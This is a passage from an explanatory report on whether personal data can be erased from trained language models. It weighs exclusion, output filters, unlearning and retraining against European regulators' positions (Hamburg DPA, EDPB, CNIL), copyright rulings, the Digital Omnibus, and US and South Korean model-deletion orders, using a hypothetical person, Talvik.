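A company can also act on the training data. Kota, a senior product manager at Microsoft, described this as the practical answer to erasure requests in *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining* (June 2026). According to Kota, privacy teams delete the source data wherever they store it and exclude the person from future training, but they do not retrain models that have already learned from the data.

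Kota argues that a company can guarantee and audit exclusion today, whereas unlearning is not yet reliable or verifiable enough for legal compliance. Kota's argument against retraining applies only if the original training was lawful, the request comes from a single person, and tests show that the model does not memorise or leak data. If any of these conditions fails, Kota thinks the company should reconsider retraining. Kota acknowledges that no enforcement case has tested the argument. Microsoft sells AI services and would benefit if regulators accepted this position, but most of the recovery tests support Kota's assessment of unlearning.

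The claim that one person's influence is "diluted across billions of parameters" is less convincing in Talvik's case, because a large model can easily store a phone number exactly. Kota's third condition would cover this only if the company had tested the model for her number.

Exclusion is also harder to guarantee for web text than for customer records. A shop can find a customer's records by account number. Anthropic does not link the personal data in its training text to individuals and admits that this limits its ability to find one person's data. The company in Talvik's case could exclude the three web addresses she names, but the next collection of web pages might contain a copy of the choir's list at a fourth. To catch such copies, the company would have to keep her name or number on file and search every new collection for it.

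No company appears to have publicly reported unlearning one named person in a model that the public uses. A company might have done so without announcing it, but outsiders have no case to examine. Unlearning methods have been tested on celebrities and invented authors, and nobody can say how they would perform for a real request.

### Web search and downloaded copies

Live web search can change what a chatbot says about someone without changing the model's weights. According to noyb, this is why ChatGPT stopped calling the Norwegian man a murderer. The correction lasts only as long as the chatbot searches and finds accurate pages. Without search, the same model would again have to answer from its weights.

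Web search can also return a person's details to a chatbot's answers after they have been removed. OpenAI, Google and Mistral all tell users that their chatbots may draw on or display material from the web. OpenAI says its removal procedure does not affect websites or search engines, so Talvik would also have to ask the choir to take down its contact list. An output filter has an advantage here because it checks the finished answer and can block the number whether it came from the weights or from a web page.

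A filter on a company's own servers does not affect copies of the model that run elsewhere. Meta said in *Privacy Matters* (2023) that it had released Llama 2 for academic and commercial use. Anyone who downloaded the weights can keep using them, whatever Meta changes in later versions. Kim et al. and Li et al. were still running unlearning experiments on a Llama 2 model in 2026.

Mistral also publishes models on the website Hugging Face, and its privacy policy states that it collects the username and email address of people who download them there. Mistral could therefore tell those people about a corrected version, but it could not make them install it, and it would have no address for anyone who had received a copy from someone else.

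## How regulators and courts treat personal data in model weights

If a model's weights contain no personal data, Talvik has no right to make the company change them. She could still ask the company to delete her data from its training files and to keep her details out of its chatbot's answers. European data protection authorities disagree about whether weights contain personal data. Even the authorities that think weights do contain it accept that a company may often take a lesser step than removing the data from the model.

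### The argument that weights contain no personal data

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from Hamburg's data protection authority, makes the clearest case that model weights do not contain personal data. Its argument begins with tokens, the fragments into which a model's software splits text. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the weights hold only numbers that make "ller" likely to follow "Mü" in some contexts.

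The authority compares these numbers with data that the European Court of Justice has treated as personal, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Each of those points to a particular person or something connected with that person, but in the authority's view a token or a statistical relationship between tokens does not, so it does not "relate" to anyone in the legal sense. The authority also rejects a comparison with encrypted files, because no key restores the training text from the weights. It cites Denmark's data protection authority, which had compared a model to a statistical report containing only aggregated results.

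The paper has a second argument for cases in which a model reproduces training data. The Court of Justice disregards ways of identifying someone if they are illegal or take disproportionate effort. The Hamburg DPA thinks extraction attacks may fall under both exceptions, because they require expertise, time and usually the original training data, and because bypassing a developer's safeguards could be a crime in Germany. The authority objects that the low cost of the attack on ChatGPT, about $200, covered only the queries and not the researchers' skill or the work of comparing the outputs with nine terabytes of text.

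The authority concludes that merely storing a language model does not count as processing personal data. People can demand access, correction or erasure for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not for the model. It also concludes that unlawful training does not make later use of the model unlawful.

The argument about tokens would also imply that databases hold no personal data. A database stores Talvik's phone number as separate characters, none of which refers to her, and only their arrangement makes them her number. If the company's model gives the full number a probability of one in four after her name, its weights encode that arrangement too. The authority is right that weights do not contain most of the training text and that a correct answer may be a guess, but neither point shows that a model has memorised nothing about anyone.

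The argument about effort is stronger for a model behind a chat window than for one whose weights anyone can download. Even with a private model, someone who obtains a few candidate numbers for Talvik can check them by ringing, without the training data. The paper also describes reproduction as happening mainly in fine-tuned models. In the ChatGPT study, however, further training as a chatbot had hidden memorised passages that a sister model completed much more readily.

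Other German authorities have taken a different view. Baden-Württemberg's data protection authority said in October 2024 that data coded as numbers may still identify a person, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. The federal data protection commissioner (BfDI, 2025) opened a public consultation by stating that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word.

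### The European Data Protection Board's test

In September 2024, Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board for a common position because the national authorities did not have one. The board replied that December in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It found that training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights and said authorities should decide case by case whether a model is anonymous.

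A model built to supply information about particular people is never anonymous. The EDPB gives the example of a model trained on recordings of someone to imitate that person's voice. For any other model to be anonymous, there must be only an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, or obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. An authority must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

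An output filter can make it less likely that someone obtains personal data by querying a model, but it does not stop someone who has the weights from extracting the data directly. A company that publishes its weights therefore cannot make the model anonymous by adding a filter to its own chatbot. The European Data Protection Board accepts that a model available only to employees may need less testing than one available to an unknown number of people.

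This test fits the evidence on memorisation better than the Hamburg position does, because it accounts for weights that encode information without containing a readable record. It also accounts for inaccurate information. If the model falsely stated that a court had convicted Talvik of fraud, the statement could still be personal data. The EDPB also warns that a model's resistance to known attacks is evidence only about those attacks, and the recovery tests support that caution.

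The main difficulty is that the EDPB sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant". Hayes and colleagues' method can produce a figure for Talvik's phone number, but a regulator would have to decide how low that figure must be.

The standard is also demanding because both likelihoods must be insignificant for every person in the training data. A model fails if even one phone number can be extracted from it, and no company can test for everyone mentioned on the web. The EDPB places the burden of proof on the company. If an authority cannot confirm from the company's documents that the measures worked, it may find that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

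Some of the documentation the EDPB suggests would reveal little about individuals. For example, the ratio of training data to weights cannot show whether a model has memorised a particular phone number.

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, applies the opinion to language models in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026). It considers that models trained on public sources are generally not anonymous, because they can provide information about people, especially public figures. This is consistent with the audits, in which models produced far more information about celebrities than about ordinary people. The celebrities' data would be enough to bring the model under data protection law, but it would not show that the model had memorised anything about Talvik.

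### Anonymous for one holder but not another

In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board published a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* for public consultation. Under the draft, the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. Suppose a hospital gives an independent research institute extracts from patient records with the names removed. The hospital can still identify the patients, but the institute may have no realistic way to do so, in which case the extracts may be anonymous for the institute. But if the institute is likely to pass them to someone who can identify the patients, they may count as personal data for the institute too.

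For a language model, the answer would depend on what each party can access. The company that trained Talvik's model holds the weights and may still have the staff directory to use as a prompt. A business that reaches the model only through a filtered chat service may be unable to extract the number. If the company publishes the weights, it cannot assume that everyone who downloads them will be as limited as that business.

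The draft also weakens Hamburg's argument about effort and illegality. The EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of identifying people. It generally assumes that people obey the law, but not where there is evidence of a concrete risk that they will ignore a prohibition. A contractual ban does not count as a legal prohibition, so a licence that forbids extraction would not be enough to make published weights anonymous. The ability of journalists, criminals, friends and neighbours to identify someone may also matter, and a friend or neighbour may recognise Talvik from the description "the firm's bookkeeper".

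The EDPB proposes three criteria for testing data:

| Criterion | When data meets it |
|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | No unique combination of attributes belongs to one person |
| No Linkage | Nobody can match a record to other data about the same person |
| No Inference | Nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about a person from the data |

Data that meets all three criteria is anonymous. If it fails any of them, the organisation has to examine whether that failure allows someone to identify a person.

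The first two criteria mainly suit tables of records, which a model does not have. The third is the most useful for weights, and the EDPB mentions AI models when explaining it. A conclusion is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights or interests and depends on the data being tested, so that nobody could have reached it from general knowledge.

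One way to check whether a conclusion about a person comes from their data is to use the same process to produce the material being tested twice, once from the original dataset and once from that dataset without the person's records. If the conclusion follows equally well from both results, it does not come from that person's data.

When A is the training procedure, A(D′) is the retrained model used to define exact unlearning, so the board makes the same comparison as the theorists. By this test, the model's ability to give Talvik's phone number depends on her data, while its answer about her home town comes partly from general patterns.

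The draft gives no numerical limit for intermediate cases like the home town. The result must be accurate and certain enough for someone to tell the person apart from others and treat that person differently. The EDPB says the criterion is not violated if an attempt to infer salaries in a large organisation succeeds for only one employee and nobody can tell which one. A short list of possible phone numbers might violate it, because a caller can check each number.

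A company cannot train a second large model for each person who writes to it. The EDPB also allows a company to trace how a model reaches a conclusion, or to show that the model could have reached it from general knowledge. Tracing is rarely possible in a large model. For a phone number, comparing it with made-up numbers is probably the most practical substitute. For a home town, the company would need a good estimate of what a model could guess from Talvik's name and workplace.

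### Two copyright rulings on what weights contain

In November 2025, courts in London and Munich reached different conclusions about whether a model's weights contain copies of copyrighted works. The High Court in London ruled first, in a case brought by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI. It held that the weights of Stable Diffusion were not an "infringing copy" because they did not store Getty's photographs. A week later, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German organisation that collects royalties for songwriters. OpenAI's models had reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs in response to simple prompts, and the court held that the lyrics were memorised in the weights and that this counted as copying. The rulings differed partly because the Munich court had recognisable lyrics before it, while the London case did not depend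 on showing that the model had memorised particular photographs. The Munich judgment was open to appeal, and the London judge gave Getty permission to appeal. Neither court decided whether weights contain personal data, which is a different test because a model can hold a fact about a person without copying any sentence about them. But the Munich reasoning is hard to reconcile with the claim that weights contain only abstract relationships between tokens.

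### What a request requires in France

The CNIL gives the most practical guidance on handling a request like Talvik's. Her rights cover the training files and, if the model is not anonymous, the model too. The company should tell her which of these it has searched and changed, so she does not mistake a deletion from the files for a deletion from the model.

The company first has to find out whether the model has memorised anything about Talvik. If it still has the training files, it can search them for her data and test whether the model reproduces any of it. The CNIL also recommends that developers prepare a set of prompts to test for memorised data. A developer may ask Talvik for prompts that reveal her data, and she could try asking the model to complete a passage from a page about her.

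If the company finds memorised data, it should confirm this and give her examples of the outputs. If it finds none but cannot rule out memorisation, the CNIL recommends telling her so. The company must also check whether an answer came from the model or from a connected web search or database, since different organisations may be responsible for each.

A company can refuse a person's request about the model if it shows that it cannot identify that person in the model. Talvik may then supply more information. The CNIL says this position reflects the current state of research and may change as methods improve.

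A person whose data is found in a model is not automatically entitled to have the model retrained. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, weighs the sensitivity of the data and the harm it could cause against the expense, computation and environmental impact of a remedy. In one of its examples, a public figure asks a developer to erase them from a language model that properly informs users about their official functions. The developer may in principle refuse, because retraining would be very expensive. In another, an insurance model reveals the financial settlement of a person's claim, and the company must in principle offer a solution.

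Talvik's case falls between these two. Retraining a large language model to remove one phone number would probably be disproportionate, but the expense would not justify doing nothing, because a filter costs much less and there is little public interest in strangers having her number. Her case would be stronger if the model also produced a false statement that she had committed fraud, because the CNIL specifically mentions the harm that false accusations can cause.

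The CNIL regards retraining as the most effective remedy and lets a company handle several requests in one run. The company normally has one month to respond and can extend this by two months in complex cases. Many developers could not retrain a large model that quickly, so the CNIL accepts a filter until the next training run. After retraining, the company would have to give the model's users the new version and, where necessary, require them by contract to stop using the old one.

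The CNIL prefers filters based on general rules to filters based on a list of people who have complained. A general rule could remove any private phone number from an answer without storing Talvik's name. A list has to be kept secure, and the gaps it creates in a chatbot's answers may reveal who is on it, as happened with the names that ChatGPT would not print. General rules work less well for her home town, because a useful chatbot has to be able to name towns and say who comes from them.

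### Output filters now, unlearning later

A second draft from July 2026, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), acknowledges that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. Its most detailed advice on the problem is in paragraph 74, which covers special categories of data, such as information about health, political opinions or sexual orientation. EU law generally prohibits organisations from processing such data. Talvik's phone number would not fall into these categories, but if the choir belonged to a church, its contact list might reveal her religious beliefs.

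A developer that collects large parts of the web will almost inevitably pick up some sensitive data. To address this, the board relies on *GC and Others*, a 2019 case about search engines. The Court of Justice held that the prohibition on processing such data applied to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, the operator had to act when someone asked it to remove a result.

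The EDPB thinks this reasoning may also apply to a developer if its activity is sufficiently similar to a search engine's and it collects the data only incidentally. It must also be difficult or impossible to tell in advance what sensitive data a collection contains, and the developer must take steps to keep the data from spreading. Paragraph 74 sets out those steps for each stage:

| Stage | What the developer should do |
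|---|---|
| Before collection | Filter out sensitive data and exclude websites that typically contain it |
| After collection | Delete sensitive data as soon as anyone finds it, including after a plausible request |
| During development | Test the model against extraction and add output filters |
| After release | Monitor the outputs and block sensitive data at once, for example with stronger filters |

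The EDPB places unlearning after these measures, "in the longer term". It says unlearning may provide an alternative to filters or retraining if a method can one day guarantee deletion. The draft reads that unlearning "should also be considered is necessary", which appears to contain a typing error. If the board meant "if necessary", a developer would have some discretion. The final version may clarify this.

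The board would accept filters for now, at least under these conditions, even for the data that the law protects most strongly, so it would be difficult to demand immediate removal from the weights for ordinary data such as a phone number. But paragraph 74 interprets the ban on sensitive data, not Article 17, so a court could still take a stricter view of an erasure request.

A filter leaves the data in the model, which is noyb's objection in its complaint about the Norwegian man. The CNIL itself describes filters as a way to limit a model's effects without deleting data from it. Under the board's 2024 opinion, a filtered model whose weights still reveal Talvik's number is not anonymous.

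The comparison with search engines only partly supports filters. The *Google Spain* ruling required suppression rather than removal, but a newspaper owned the delisted page and was entitled to keep it. Here, the company owns the weights and created them by processing Talvik's data. It therefore needs a better justification for leaving her data in its own model than that someone else published the data lawfully.

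The board's better argument is that unlearning is not yet reliable, as the recovery tests showed. A company that uses a filter at least knows the data is still in the model. On current evidence, the board's order of priorities is reasonable for a model that stays on the company's servers, but it gives much less protection to people whose data is in published weights.

### When an authority can order more

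If a company trained its model unlawfully, authorities can take measures including fines and temporary limits on processing, according to the EDPB. They may order the company to erase the unlawfully processed part of a dataset or, if this is not possible, the whole dataset or the model itself. They can also order the erasure of someone's personal data even if that person has not asked for it.

Any measure an authority imposes must be proportionate. The authority may consider the risks to individuals, the seriousness of the violation, the amount of personal data involved, the technical and financial feasibility of the remedy, and whether the company could correct the problem by retraining. A single phone number from a public web page would hardly justify destroying a model with many users, but the case would be much stronger if the company had used health records on a large scale without a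 legal basis.

The effect of unlawful training on later use of a model depends on whether personal data remains in the weights. If it does, an authority must decide case by case whether continued use is lawful, and any other organisation that adopts the model should check appropriately how the developer trained it. If the developer has made the model anonymous, the GDPR no longer covers its operation, and the earlier violation should not affect later use. The Hamburg authority reaches that result for every language model, whereas the EDPB requires evidence that each model is anonymous. The EDPB's approach gives developers a reason to invest in removal methods that a regulator can verify.

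The opinion also encourages measures that go beyond a company's legal duties. A developer could wait between collecting data and training on it, to give people time to object. It could accept erasure requests even when none of the grounds in Article 17 applies. It could also let people report memorised data with the prompts that reveal it, then try unlearning methods on those cases. Such reports would give researchers requests from real private individuals, which they largely lack.

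In December 2024, the Italian data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million, partly because it found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis. In March 2026, a court in Rome annulled the fine on jurisdictional grounds, without deciding whether the training was lawful or whether the weights contained personal data.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The amendment would allow a limited amount of sensitive data to remain in AI training data and models if the developer had taken measures to avoid collecting it. A developer that found such data would have to remove it or, if removal took disproportionate effort, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

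The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, announced its position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German trade report, explains that the Council would allow sensitive data only if it remains incidentally, not if a developer collects it on purpose. Companies would have to delete any they find or, where deletion is technically impossible, prevent it from appearing in outputs or reaching others.

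A rule that excused companies from removing data only when removal was technically impossible would be strict, because a company can almost always remove data by retraining. If disproportionate effort were also an excuse, most companies would not have to retrain a large model for one person. The duty to keep data from third parties could prevent a company from publishing weights that it knows contain someone's health information, because a filter would not protect the copies that others download.

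Two other parts of the Council's position would affect ordinary data such as Talvik's phone number. The Council would state explicitly that companies may rely on a legitimate interest when they use personal data to develop and operate AI. They would still have to weigh that interest against people's rights, and KIberblick reports that people could object whatever legal basis a company used. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the Council also decided to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data. The Commission had wanted to narrow the definition, and the EDPB had opposed the change.

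The Council proposes a separate rule on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. Such data would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind the codes. This resembles the approach in the board's anonymisation draft. The rule would not necessarily exempt model weights, because someone who can make a model output "Mira Talvik" and her number can identify her without decoding anything.

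None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia, Talvik's country, voted against the Council's position. The European Parliament was due to agree its own position in February 2027, after which the institutions could begin negotiations. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) describes the camps in Parliament as still far apart in early October. noyb criticised the Council's text for creating "massive loopholes for AI".

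### The United States and South Korea

California's AB 1008, a law in force since January 2025, specifies that personal information under the state's privacy act can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that can output personal information. The Hamburg argument about tokens would therefore fail in California, because the definition depends on what a system can output, not on how it stores the information.

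This doesn't necessarily give a Californian in Talvik's position a stronger right to erasure. California's right to deletion covers information that a business collected from the person who asks, and the company took Talvik's number from other people's websites. The privacy act also excludes much information lawfully available to the public. If a filter reliably blocks Talvik's number, a company might also argue that its system falls outside the act's new definition because it can no longer output the number, even though the weights still can.

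The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made companies delete whole models. In 2021, the photo storage company Everalbum agreed to delete face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos, after the FTC accused it of misleading users about the technology. A year later, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete models built with data its weight-loss app had collected from children without proper parental consent.

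Deleting a model avoids having to find one person's data in it. But these orders were settlements over how companies had treated their own customers, and the models served particular products, so the orders offer little guidance on removing one person from a general language model. Deletion also destroys everything the model has learned, so it suits cases where the whole training process was unlawful much better than it suits a single erasure request.

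South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission used the same remedy in January 2025. It found that the payment service Kakao Pay had passed data on about 40 million users to the Chinese company Alipay without their consent. Alipay had used the data to build a model that scored customers for Apple's payment system. The commission fined Kakao Pay and ordered Alipay to destroy the model.
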